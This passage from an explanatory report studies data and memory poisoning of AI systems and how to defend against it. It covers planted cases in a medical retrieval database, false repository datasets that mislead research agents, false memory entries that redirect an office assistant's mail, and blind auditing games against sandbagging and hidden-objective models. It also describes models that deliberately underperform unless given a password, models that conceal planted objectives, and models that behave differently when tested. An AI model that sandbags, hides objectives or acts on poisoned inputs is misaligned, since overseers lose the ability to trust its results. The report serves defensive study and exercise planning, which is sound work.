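| Task | No retrieval | Clean database | Poisoned database | Only cases where the software retrieved poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU X-ray | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 87.4 |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
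| Classifying bowel tissue | 45.4 | 92.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |

The attack did modest damage on X-ray questions, which GPT-5 could mostly answer by itself, and severe damage on tissue images, where the model depended on the database. In these tests, the model received only one retrieved case at a time, so a planted case never competed with a genuine one. Removing either the image changes or the false text weakened the attack, as expected from the two conditions.

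Yang, Zheng and colleagues also tried seven filters on one X-ray database. Without a filter, a planted case ranked first for 32.6% of queries and appeared in the top five for 75.9%. Most filters barely changed these rates, but discarding suspiciously close matches lowered the first-place rate to 25.2%, and discarding cases whose image and report didn't fit together lowered the top-five rate to 57.9%. The test didn't measure how many genuine cases the filters would discard, so it's unclear whether the gains are worth having.

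Two doctoral students in medicine, each searching a pool of 200 reports, also struggled to find the altered ones. Their average F1 score was 0.09 when 2 reports were altered and 0.49 when 20 were. A reader who finds every altered report and flags nothing else would score 1. Two readers are too few for a firm conclusion, and they judged only the text. A radiologist who compared each report with its image might do much better.

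### False datasets and research agents

Some agents search for their own data, so an attacker doesn't need access to an organisation's database to manipulate them. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) tested whether a false dataset in an open repository could change the conclusions of an honest researcher's agent.

They started with real data on five topics, including hiring discrimination, police traffic stops and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic they made one false version that contradicted the original finding and another that exaggerated it, both with misleading descriptions. They uploaded one version at a time to GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle or the Open Science Framework. They kept the pages private so that the public wouldn't see the false data, but made them look public to the agents.

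Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) then researched each topic. None of the prompts mentioned a dataset, and the person who wrote them was not the one who had altered the data. With three prompts per topic and five repeats, there were 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the false data in 84% of runs. In 50%, the false findings appeared in the agents' results with no caveat. Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to honest error. The attack's rate of complete success ranged from 31% for Codex to 62% for Gemini. It made no measurable difference whether the false data contradicted the truth or exaggerated it.

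A longer prompt that asked for critical analysis cut the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%. But the agents flagged the false data in only 6% of runs with this prompt, compared with 3% with the simplest one. They mostly failed to find the dataset, or dropped it because it didn't suit their chosen method.

Agents were sometimes misled even when they also found the genuine data. Some relied on the false dataset's description to criticise the genuine one, and one wrongly stated that the false study was pre-registered.

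The team then ran another 450 tests with two defences. The first was an instruction to act as a rigorous and sceptical scientist. The second added a provenance audit with five checks:

1. Look for credible papers that use the dataset.
2. Look at signs of reputation, such as downloads, stars and citations.
3. Look for statistical anomalies, such as impossible values.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same subject.
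5. Consider whether someone may have manipulated it.

| Share of runs in which | Simple prompt | Sceptical scientist | Scientist and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the false data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False findings reached the results, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| The agent flagged the data | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

False findings got through without a caveat in none of the 150 runs with the audit, compared with 16.7% of runs with the scientist instruction alone. The true rate with the audit could still be about 2%. The audit also advised against using genuine datasets in three cases, which the team counts as a false positive rate of 2.0%.

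When a warning from any one of the three agents counted as a detection, the detection rate with the audit rose further, to 96%. False alarms would presumably rise as well.

The comparison with other datasets had the strongest link to an agent's overall risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. This shows which checks the agents relied on, but not how well each would work alone, because the team tested all five together. The comparison is probably the hardest check to fool, though on a new subject there may be no other datasets to compare with. An attacker can easily inflate download counts, but data that agree with several independent datasets can't be far from the truth.

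Gyevnár and colleagues used only tables of data on social questions and did not include fake papers to support their false datasets. A better-funded attacker could include such papers.

### False memories

Many assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or a client's address. Memory poisoning means getting a false entry into those notes. O'Flaherty (2026) explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the effect of an ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, while a false memory can resurface weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in. Memory adds a third condition to the attack, because the assistant must first save the false entry.

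Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested 16 attacks on simulated office assistants that handle email and calendars. They used five memory systems, each with four language models. In one attack, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. The assistant saves the address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. On average, the assistants saved 98% of the false entries and acted on about 60%.

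Testing an assistant on ordinary tasks would not reveal poisoned memories. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that ten agents scored between 91% and 97% on clean tasks, yet poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of their responses toward the attacker's goal.

These rates may be higher than they would be for assistants in everyday use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack was tested mostly in idealised settings, where its developers reported that over 95% of false entries were saved to memory. Torres and colleagues' assistants had memories of only five simulated working days, so there were few other entries to retrieve instead of a false one. An assistant with years of notes might retrieve the false entry less often.

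Software that detects prompt injection is not enough protection. One detector that Torres and colleagues tried missed every attack. Another, which asked a ChatGPT model to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of the messages written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact. A false email address contains no instruction for such software to detect.

The best public evidence of real attempts to manipulate an AI assistant's memory comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to do this. The companies had hidden the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted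 source. All the companies were legitimate businesses promoting themselves, and some worked in health or finance.

This shows that companies are trying to alter memories, but not how often they succeed. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an AI agent remembers hidden text from a web page as a lasting "fact". As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned memory causing harm in a hospital, bank or public agency.

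### Approved sources

The simplest defence is to let the system read only from a list of approved sources. A hospital assistant might search the hospital's own guidelines and the drug regulator's website, but not the open web. This stops strangers from planting documents, unless they can edit an approved source. The hospital has to pay someone to maintain the list, and the assistant will miss useful information that isn't on it.

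The list also has to approve particular datasets and publishers rather than whole websites, with signatures to show that nobody has changed the files. Such a list would have kept out Gyevnár and colleagues' false data. Approving whole websites would have let most of it in, because GitHub and Kaggle are reputable sites that many researchers use. However, an insider who is allowed to edit an approved source can still poison it.

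### Trust labels

A system that reads outside material can label each passage with its origin and how far to trust it. The label has to stay with the passage. If an assistant summarises a stranger's email and saves the summary, the summary should keep the email's label, or it will later look like the assistant's own knowledge. A summary of several sources should take the label of the least trusted source.

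Torres and colleagues tested labels as part of a larger defence. In its strictest form, a language model scores each possible memory from 0 to 1 on seven questions. The software rejects anything that scores below 0.6 for safety, meaning that it could change the assistant's behaviour in harmful ways. It then combines the other six scores:

F = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source) / 2 + 0.4 × (average of the other four)

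The sensitivity score is high when the entry doesn't involve sensitive data. The source score is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.3 for a client and 0 for an unknown outsider. The software rejects the entry if the overall score, F, is below 0.4. An entry that scores 0.5 on everything except source gets an F of 0.35 if it comes from an unknown outsider, so the software rejects it. The same entry from a colleague gets 0.59 and passes, unless a second model detects signs that someone manipulated the first model.

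With three of the four language models, these rules reduced the share of false entries that the assistant saved, to an average of 15%. With the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, it still saved 77%. The team then added a screen that uses the saved labels to recheck memories when the assistant retrieves them. The share of attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour fell below 12% with the three stronger models and to about 20% with Llama.

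The defence needs extra model calls, and it made most assistants slightly worse at recalling ordinary facts. The team chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew the rules.

The labels also favour insiders, since text from a colleague's account starts with a source score of 0.8, even if a criminal is using the account. Prompts from the buttons that Microsoft found could even get full trust, because they appear in the box where the user normally types and a poorly designed system would label them as coming from the user. Software should treat text from a link as outside material, even when the user clicked the link.

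### One answer per document

Another approach is to ask the model the same question separately with each retrieved document, then take a vote among the answers. This applies the voting defence for training data to retrieved documents, so one false document can affect only one vote, however persuasive it is.

As with training data, one planted item can narrow the lead by at most two votes. With five documents, a single planted one could have decided a three-to-two vote but not a four-to-one vote, so the system could pass questions with three-to-two votes to a person.

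With five documents, the method requires five model calls instead of one. It fails when the answer depends on combining documents, such as a dosing guideline and a patient's kidney results. Like other tests of agreement, it also rejects true information that only one document contains.

An attacker can respond to voting by planting more documents. In the X-ray database that Yang, Zheng and colleagues attacked, at least one planted case reached the top five results for about three-quarters of queries. They did not test voting, but it would probably have helped if usually only one of the five was planted. Voting is poorly suited to memory, because an assistant may have only one entry for a colleague's address.

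### Permission to remember, and for how long

Many assistants decide for themselves what to save to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. A builder can instead require the user to approve each new memory, or at least each one that came from an outside source.

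Saving only what seems useful is not enough protection, because a false address looks just as useful as a real one. An existing filter of this kind, which was not built for security, admitted an average of 84% of Torres and colleagues' false entries. A separate paper also called *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to get past selective memory.

Asking users to approve each memory entry interrupts them, and they may start to approve everything. It also doesn't help when the user believes a false message. A compromise is to save harmless preferences automatically and ask only about entries that could redirect money, messages or medical care.

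Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do damage. A bank's assistant could delete a supplier's new account number after 30 days unless an employee confirms it. Staff would have to spend time confirming true entries, and an attacker could still use the false one within the 30 days or send it again later. The 30 days should not restart each time the assistant uses an entry, because a false entry that comes up often would never expire. Microsoft recommends that users review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory periodically.

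### Approving consequential actions

Some false material will get past all of these checks, so the last defence is to stop the system from acting on it without human approval. An assistant could draft a payment to a new account or a change of prescription, but software outside the model would block the action until a person approved it. The block has to be outside the model because a manipulated model might skip a step that it controls.

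The person approving a payment needs to see where the payment details came from. "Pay £40,000 to this account?" is easy to approve without thinking. The request is much easier to judge if it also shows that the account number is new and came from an outside email three weeks ago. The employee can then call the supplier on a number the bank already had. Checking takes time, so a bank would probably reserve it for large payments and new recipients, which leaves small thefts possible.

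Approval is less useful when the system only gives advice. A clinician can reject a suggested diagnosis, and Zuo and colleagues recommend letting clinicians veto any retrieved case that affects a patient's care. But the clinician has to notice that something is wrong, and the altered reports in the May 2026 study were hard to spot. Approving a research agent's final report comes too late, because any false data have already shaped the analysis. It would be better for a researcher to approve the list of datasets before the agent starts work.

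## How is a realistic poisoning exercise run?

In a realistic poisoning exercise, one team plants a harmless backdoor in an isolated copy of a system, and a second team tries to find and remove it without knowing what it is. The exercise can test whether safeguards and the people who use them work together, whereas experiments on filters and scanners usually test one safeguard at a time. Hospitals, financial authorities and armed forces hold large exercises on cyber-attacks, but there appear to be no published results from an exercise that poisoned a copy of a working organisation's AI system.

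### Three kinds of exercise

| Exercise | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, often called a tabletop exercise | Staff talk through an imagined incident | Whether people know who decides, whom to call and how to work without the system | Whether anyone would have noticed the poisoning |
| Technical test | Engineers poison a copy of the pipeline and run their usual checks on it | How much poison an attack needs, and how much the checks catch | Whether staff who didn't know about the poison would understand the warnings |
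| Blind exercise | Defenders investigate without knowing what the other team planted, if anything | Whether people and tools together find the poison in the time available | How often they would succeed in general, unless they repeat the exercise many times |

A discussion is the cheapest kind of exercise, and it can expose serious gaps within an afternoon. Suppose a facilitator tells the 50 hospitals that share a lung cancer model that someone may have poisoned it. The hospitals may discover that nobody has the authority to switch the model off everywhere, or that they don't have enough radiologists to read the X-rays without it. They can fix both problems without running a technical test.

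The largest recent example in health care was Operation Vital Signs, a two-day online discussion in July 2026. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) describes it as the first national tabletop exercise designed for the US health sector, with an average attendance of over 500. Participants worked through the loss of login systems and outside services that many health organisations rely on. A poisoned vendor model could cause similar disruption, but the summary does not mention AI. The council planned to review a public report on the exercise in November 2026.

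AI may feature more in later exercises. The council is preparing a playbook for recovering from AI incidents. It stressed resilience testing and coordination between security staff and data scientists in *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025).

Financial authorities have also focused on conventional attacks. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) completed a cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury describes the scenario as a large-scale cyber-attack across all G7 jurisdictions, with finance ministries, central banks and supervisors taking part.

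In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 also intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not set a date. These exercises may not cover poisoning either. The communiqué from that week's meeting, as quoted by the Italian newswire Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, concerns the effect of advanced AI models on cyber risk in finance, which suggests that the exercises would deal with attackers who use AI rather than attacks on a bank's own models. The US Army's tabletop exercise in April 2026 covered another subject, the use of AI in cyber defence, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

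The US defence research agency DARPA is planning exercises that are closer to a technical test. Its SABER programme aims to build a red team that can attack battlefield AI systems under realistic conditions. DARPA says nobody has demonstrated attacks such as data poisoning in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four planned exercises over nine months with uncrewed ground vehicles, followed by a similar stage with drones. The early exercises are meant to establish baseline measures for both attackers and defenders.

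Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, argues that testers have focused too much on the model and should also attack the sensors, data pipelines and communication links around it. The programme appears to have published no results so far. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests, so the full results may not appear for some time.

### A blind exercise with five models

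The most useful published example of a blind exercise comes from AI safety research. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people trained some models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the password switches the planted behaviour off.

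The red team then handed five models to a blue team of similar size. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless decoys. The red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms. For comparison, the blue team had a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers.

The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase, in which it could question the models and inspect their activations but not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three decoys as sandbaggers. In the second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

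This result doesn't show that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing. Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 of the five models right on average, but it would get one or none right about 19% of the time. Even four correct answers would have been weak evidence of skill, because guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. With ten models, nine correct answers would be convincing, because guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

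The attackers' effort also mattered. In an earlier trial game, the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging, and the blue team's simple methods mostly worked. An organisation that plants an obvious backdoor will therefore learn little about its defences against a skilled attacker.

Several other methods looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but by then everyone knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. The same caution applies to any technical test, because engineers who know what is in the data can choose a tool that suits it.

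The game drew on a blind audit that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues reported in 2025, in which investigators examined a model with a planted hidden objective. Taylor and colleagues added decoys designed to provoke false accusations. In one method from the earlier audit, investigators have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, hoping it will reveal something it learned to conceal as an assistant. This method has had mixed results since, and it showed no promise when Taylor and colleagues tried it after their game.

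It worked better in a much larger set of tests, *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
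| Chat, and having the model write the user's message | About 35% |
| The same, with a second model supplying many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, and having the model continue plain text, with varied prompts (the best result) | 58.0% |
| Chat, and adjusting the model's activations towards honesty (the worst result) | 22.3% |

Some tools found good clues when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes barely used the tool, missed the useful part of the output, or drew no conclusion from it. Hospital staff could have the same problems with a good scanner, which is a strong reason to test the staff and the scanner together.

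Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded at least 82% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the overall average implies only about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations. A red team should therefore plant its backdoor the way the expected attacker would, or the result may reflect the planting method more than the defence.

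### Planning an exercise for the hospitals

Suppose the 50 hospitals want to know whether one dishonest employee could get a backdoor past their checks. They decide that this insider can add X-rays with false reports to one hospital's archive, but can't change the training code, see the results of the data filter or reach the other 49 archives. The red team has to keep to these limits. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly, as a dishonest vendor could, so the hospitals would be testing a different threat if they copied its rules.

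The red team next chooses the poison budget, which is the number of poisoned images the insider adds. In the earlier example of counting flagged images by hospital, an insider who added fewer than 47 images would usually escape notice. The red team could therefore try 40, 100 and 250. If 40 images are too few to create a working backdoor, missing them does little harm. If 100 are enough but the checks catch only the insider who adds 250, the hospitals need better checks. Each budget needs several training runs, because chance alone can make the same attack succeed in one run and mostly fail in another.

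The hospitals should require written approval from an executive responsible for patient safety, the heads of security and data protection, and every hospital whose X-rays are in the copy. Nobody on the red team should be able to approve the exercise. The approval should also set a date for destroying the poisoned material and name a referee from outside both teams who can stop the exercise at any time.

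The referee also deals with confusion between the exercise and real events. Defenders who believe they have found a real attack might switch off the clinical system, accuse a colleague or call a regulator. Staff should know that exercises happen but not when, and should be able to reach the referee before taking any of those steps. If the referee says an alarm is not part of the exercise, staff should treat it as real.

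The worst possible outcome is for the exercise to poison the real model. The copy therefore needs its own storage and accounts, and no network connection to the clinical system or the real training data. Three further barriers would help:

- The exercise team signs every file in the copy, clean or poisoned, with exercise keys that the real training software rejects. Because all the files have such signatures, they don't give the poison away to the defenders.
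- The referee records the hash of every poisoned image at each stage of processing, and the real training software refuses any file on that list.
- Clinical computers load only models that carry the hospitals' normal release signature, which the exercise models never receive.

The hash list is the weakest of these, since resizing an image changes its hash.

The red team should plant a behaviour that would do little damage if the model leaked despite precautions. Suppose the lung cancer model also records whether an X-ray shows the chest from the front or the side. The red team could make it record "side" whenever a small printed shape appears on a front view, and leave its cancer readings unchanged. If the model leaked, the trigger would then cause clerical errors rather than missed cancers.

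This choice makes the exercise less realistic. A wrong view label may attract less attention than a wrong cancer reading, and monitoring of missed cancers can't detect it. The exercise would still fairly test the data filter and the model scanner. To test clinical monitoring, the hospitals would need a second exercise with planted cancer errors, old X-rays and stricter approval.

### From the clean twin to the destroyed model

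The red team also trains an unpoisoned model for comparison, using the same settings and the same data except that clean X-rays replace the poisoned ones. Without it, the team can't tell which odd behaviours come from the poison. Hu and colleagues made this comparison when they planted a malicious command in command-line agents. The unpoisoned models never issued the command, even when the trigger was present, so the trigger alone could not explain the behaviour. The poisoning did not show up in ordinary scores on clean tasks, where the largest poisoned agents matched the reference command exactly 11.5% of the time and the unpoisoned one 11.9%.

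Before the defenders start, the referee should check that the backdoor works, because otherwise the defenders could get credit for stopping an attack that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. Their decoys could score no more than five points below the models they were made from.

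The referee then writes down the trigger, the poisoned images and the identity of each model, and gives both teams a hash of this record so that anyone can later confirm it hasn't changed.

The defenders receive the models under neutral names, with their usual tools, the training data and its provenance records, and a fixed amount of time. The models should include the clean twin and perhaps one trained on X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner, which will look unusual even though it hasn't been poisoned. The defenders give each model a probability of being poisoned and explain their evidence. To win outright in Taylor and colleagues' game, the blue team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every decoy at most 50%, with evidence the referee could follow.

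The hospitals can test monitoring by replaying several months of old X-rays through the models and counting the time in simulated days. This test will probably make the defenders look better than they would in practice, because they know to look for something and several of the models they are checking are poisoned, whereas real poisoning is presumably rare.

When the time is up, the referee opens the record and the defenders compare it with their notes. The most useful discovery may be a correct warning that somebody dismissed. The defenders then try to repair the model, even if they failed to find the backdoor, and the referee uses the trigger to test whether the repair worked.

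Repairing a model can be easier than diagnosing it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was not a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a simple password may be easier to restore than others. Reese and colleagues, reporting on the TrojAI programme, consider completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem. A low attack success rate after repair is therefore not enough to justify returning the exercise model to service.

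Finally, the team destroys the poisoned images, the models, any intermediate versions and all the backups, and the referee checks them off against an inventory. The hospitals keep the results, the logs and the list of hashes. They can still use the hashes to block the poisoned files, but nobody can reconstruct an X-ray from them.

### What to measure

Souly and colleagues evaluated their backdoors with three of the measures in the table: attack success rate, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. The others measure the defence. The results in the last column are invented.

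| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of X-rays with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears | 276 of 300 (92%) |
| Clean accuracy | Share of X-rays without the trigger that the model reads correctly | 95.0%, and 95.1% for the clean twin |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Share of X-rays with a similar but wrong shape on which the planted behaviour does not appear | 285 of 300 (95%) |
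| Share of poison caught | Poisoned images removed before training, divided by all those inserted | 90 of 250 (36%) |
| False positive rate | Share of clean images that the filter flags | 1% |
| Time to detection | Time from the poisoned model's first simulated patient to the first correct report of the problem | 26 days |
| Time to recovery | Time from that report until a trusted replacement is in use | 9 days |

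Near-trigger accuracy shows how precise the backdoor is. High precision helps the attacker because the planted behaviour rarely appears by accident and the trigger is harder to find, since some scanners rely on the backdoor also responding to approximate versions of its trigger. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoors were precise, so a tester who had nearly guessed the trigger would usually not have seen the model switch languages.

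The share of poison caught can be misleading by itself. In the example, the filter removed 90 images, but the remaining 160 still created a backdoor that worked 92% of the time. The 250 images also share one trigger, so they test the filter against a single attack. Even a filter that caught all of them might miss every poisoned image in a different attack.

Some exercises will end before anyone finds the backdoor. The referee should record these as "not detected within 180 days", or however long the simulation lasted. Leaving them out of the average detection time would make the defenders look faster than they were.

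### When should a result change a deployment decision?

The hospitals should agree on this before the exercise, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards. It helps to convert the measures into a number of affected patients:

wrong readings = X-rays per day × share with the trigger × attack success rate × days until detection

Suppose a hospital reads 500 X-rays a day, and a real attacker's trigger would appear in one in 1,000. With the invented results above, the model would misread about 12 X-rays before staff detected the problem (500 × 0.001 × 0.92 × 26). If staff had noticed nothing after 180 days, it would have misread about 83. If all 50 hospitals used the model and each took 26 days to notice, the total would be about 600. These estimates assume that staff suspend the model as soon as they detect the problem.

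The case for restricting a model is clearest when the insider could actually plant a backdoor and the defenders did not find it in time. The hospitals could still let the model move urgent X-rays up the queue, but a radiologist should read every case until the checks improve. If recovery is too slow, the hospitals need a tested older version on standby before launch. For example, staff might need nine days to replace the model when the radiologists can manage without it for only three.

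False alarms matter too. If the defenders suspect the clean twin as often as the poisoned model, their checks aren't detecting the poisoning, and the hospitals shouldn't count them as a safeguard.

Delay can also harm patients if the model finds cancers that radiologists would miss. A bad result is therefore a better reason to limit what a helpful model can decide than to abandon it. A good result applies only while the system stays similar, so the hospitals should repeat the exercise after changing their pretrained model, data suppliers or filters.

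Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated AI red team or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. The red team could run the exercise, but neither the team nor the developers should decide whether to deploy the model, since the red team may want its attack to matter and the developers will want to launch.

### What a clean result means

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 random inputs and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is at most about 0.3%. For n tests with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.03% would take about 10,000 tests.

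Even a rate of 0.3% would allow one or two failures a day at a hospital that reads 500 X-rays. The bigger limitation is that the result applies only to inputs like those tested. If the trigger is a printed shape that appears on none of the test X-rays, the result doesn't show how the model behaves when the shape is present, no matter how many X-rays are tested.

Random tests do somewhat better if the trigger is a trait that real patients have. If one patient in 1,000 has the trait, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such patient. But the testers also have to recognise the failure. A model that gets 5% of X-rays wrong will make about 50 errors in the sample anyway, and one more caused by the trigger will look like the rest. The 0.3% limit is therefore most useful for unmistakable failures, such as an agent running a forbidden command.

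A backdoored language model can also pass a test that includes the trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, Hu and colleagues' largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for only 10.5% of the test prompts. If a backdoor had a 2% chance of working on each try, even a tester who knew the trigger would need about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the planted behaviour at least once.

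A clean result is more informative when defenders know how often they find a backdoor that is really there, and a blind exercise can give them that figure. Suppose the exercise shows that they find 80% of planted backdoors and wrongly flag 10% of clean models. If 1% of models from a certain kind of supplier have a backdoor, clearing a new model from such a supplier lowers the chance that it has one from 1% to about 0.2%.

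That estimate needs many exercises to be precise. Finding eight backdoors out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The estimate also applies only to backdoors like the ones the red team planted. The supplier's base rate of 1% is invented, because nobody knows the real one.

### Attackers who adapt

After an exercise, the defenders will adjust their tools to catch the backdoor they missed. If the red team reuses that backdoor next year, the score will rise even if the hospitals are no safer against any other attack. The red team should therefore study the new defences and change its attack.

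Taylor and colleagues' red team aimed two techniques at methods the defenders were likely to use. It trained its sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform, to imitate the answers of a real weaker model. This made them harder to detect than training them on answers from a model told to do badly. The red team also planted odd habits in the models, which caused false alarms in a detector based on their activations.

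The hospitals could run two rounds to find out how much their defence depends on secrecy. In the first, the red team knows only what an ordinary employee would know. In the second, it also gets the filter's code and settings and can test its poisoned images against the filter without limit. If the defenders catch the first attack but not the second, their protection depends on keeping those details secret, and a leak or a dishonest member of the security team could remove it.

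Most defences will probably do badly in the second round, but they may still help against an employee who gets one attempt and no feedback. The second round is the realistic one for a vendor's model, because a vendor can rehearse against published scanners. Some language models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a test should look as much like normal use as possible.

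## What should happen once poisoning is suspected?

Staff who suspect poisoning should save copies of the model, its data and its logs, and limit what the model can do while they investigate. They can usually do this without switching it off completely. The most reliable repair is to retrain without any of the poisoned data, which usually requires knowing where each example came from. Less demanding repairs have removed some backdoors in experiments but left others working.

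### The order of work

1. Copy the model, training data, provenance records and logs to storage that the suspected person or supplier can't reach.
2. Limit or suspend the system.
3. Switch to a fallback that staff have rehearsed.
4. Find the affected data and every model trained on them.
5. Repair or replace the model.
6. Test it again and bring it back in stages.
7. Review decisions that the model has already influenced.

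The last step should start as soon as staff know which decisions to review, because a patient whose cancer was missed can't wait for engineers to finish the repair.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment, because containment can destroy evidence. Resetting an assistant's memory, for example, stops a false entry from doing more harm but also deletes the entry. Suspending a model's automatic decisions changes no files, so a hospital can do this immediately while engineers make the copies. The logs should include the model's original answers, since many models answer differently when an investigator repeats the same input.

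Which limit to impose first depends on the system. The framework suggests disabling an agent's tools and quarantining the sources a retrieval system reads. In its example of how to divide responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work, and lawyers advise. A hospital would also want a senior clinician involved, to judge what patients would lose without the model.

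Falling back on human review requires enough staff. If a model had been clearing 200 of a hospital's X-rays a day without a human reading them, radiologists would need ten extra hours a day to read them at three minutes each. Another vendor's model could read some of them, as long as it doesn't share a pretrained model or training data with the suspect one.

### When is suspicion enough to switch a system off?

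Withdrawing a useful model also does harm. Suppose the lung cancer model helps radiologists at the 50 hospitals find 10 cancers a week that they would otherwise miss. If it has a backdoor, it also makes them miss 20 a week that they would otherwise find. If p is the probability that the backdoor is real, radiologists will find on average 10 − 20p more cancers a week with the model than without it. Switching it off is better only if p is above 50%.

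The hospitals could instead have radiologists read every X-ray first and use the model only to prompt a second look. Suppose the model still helps find 8 of the 10 extra cancers, and the backdoor's harm falls to one missed cancer a week. The restricted model then finds 8 − p more cancers than no model, which is better than normal use once p exceeds about 11%, and better than switching off at any p. These numbers are invented, but a restriction that keeps most of the benefit will generally be worth imposing on much weaker evidence than a full shutdown would require.

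A sudden change in the model's results would not usually justify even the restriction, because only about one such change in 220 was an attack in the earlier monitoring example. A cluster of missed cancers in one group of patients, together with suspicious training images signed by one technician, might well justify it.

A bank that suspects a backdoor in its fraud detector has to allow for an attacker who controls how often the trigger appears. A backdoor that has let through three fraudulent transfers could let through thousands tomorrow, so past losses are a poor guide to the risk. But switching off the detector would help every other fraudster. The bank could keep the detector running and add simple rules that don't depend on it, such as a limit on transfers to new recipients.

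Someone might also fake signs of poisoning to get a good model withdrawn. This is another reason to prefer restrictions that staff can quickly reverse.

### Four ways to repair a model

| Repair | Does it remove a backdoor? | What staff must know first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | Yes, if that version and everything it was built on are clean | When the poisoning began | Lower accuracy on current patients |
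| Retrain without the suspect source | Yes, if all the poison came from that source | Which source to remove | A full training run and new validation |
| Train further on clean data | Sometimes | Ideally, what the attacker planted | A small fraction of the original training |
| Machine unlearning | Sometimes | Usually some of the poisoned examples, or the trigger | Less computing than retraining, but sometimes a large loss of accuracy |

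### Going back to an earlier model

Returning to an earlier version is the fastest repair, and it can also serve as the fallback, but finding a clean one is difficult. Suppose the hospitals retrain every six months and discover the poisoning a year after the first poisoned image arrived. That delay is at the upper end of Abtahi and colleagues' estimate for detecting tampering with a radiology model. The current version and the one before it are then both suspect, and the newest clean version is 12 to 18 months old.

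An append-only record of when each image arrived would let the team identify a model version trained before the poison arrived. Without one, the team can run the images with missed cancers through each old version. If an old version finds most of the cancers, it may predate the poison, though it could also differ for ordinary reasons. If every version started from the same backdoored pretrained model, reverting to an older one won't remove the backdoor. The team also has to trace compressed copies and fine-tuned versions, which may have inherited the backdoor.

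An old model will probably be less accurate on current patients and may need closer supervision. The poisoned images also remain in the archive, so the next retraining could bring the backdoor back.

### Retraining, with and without records

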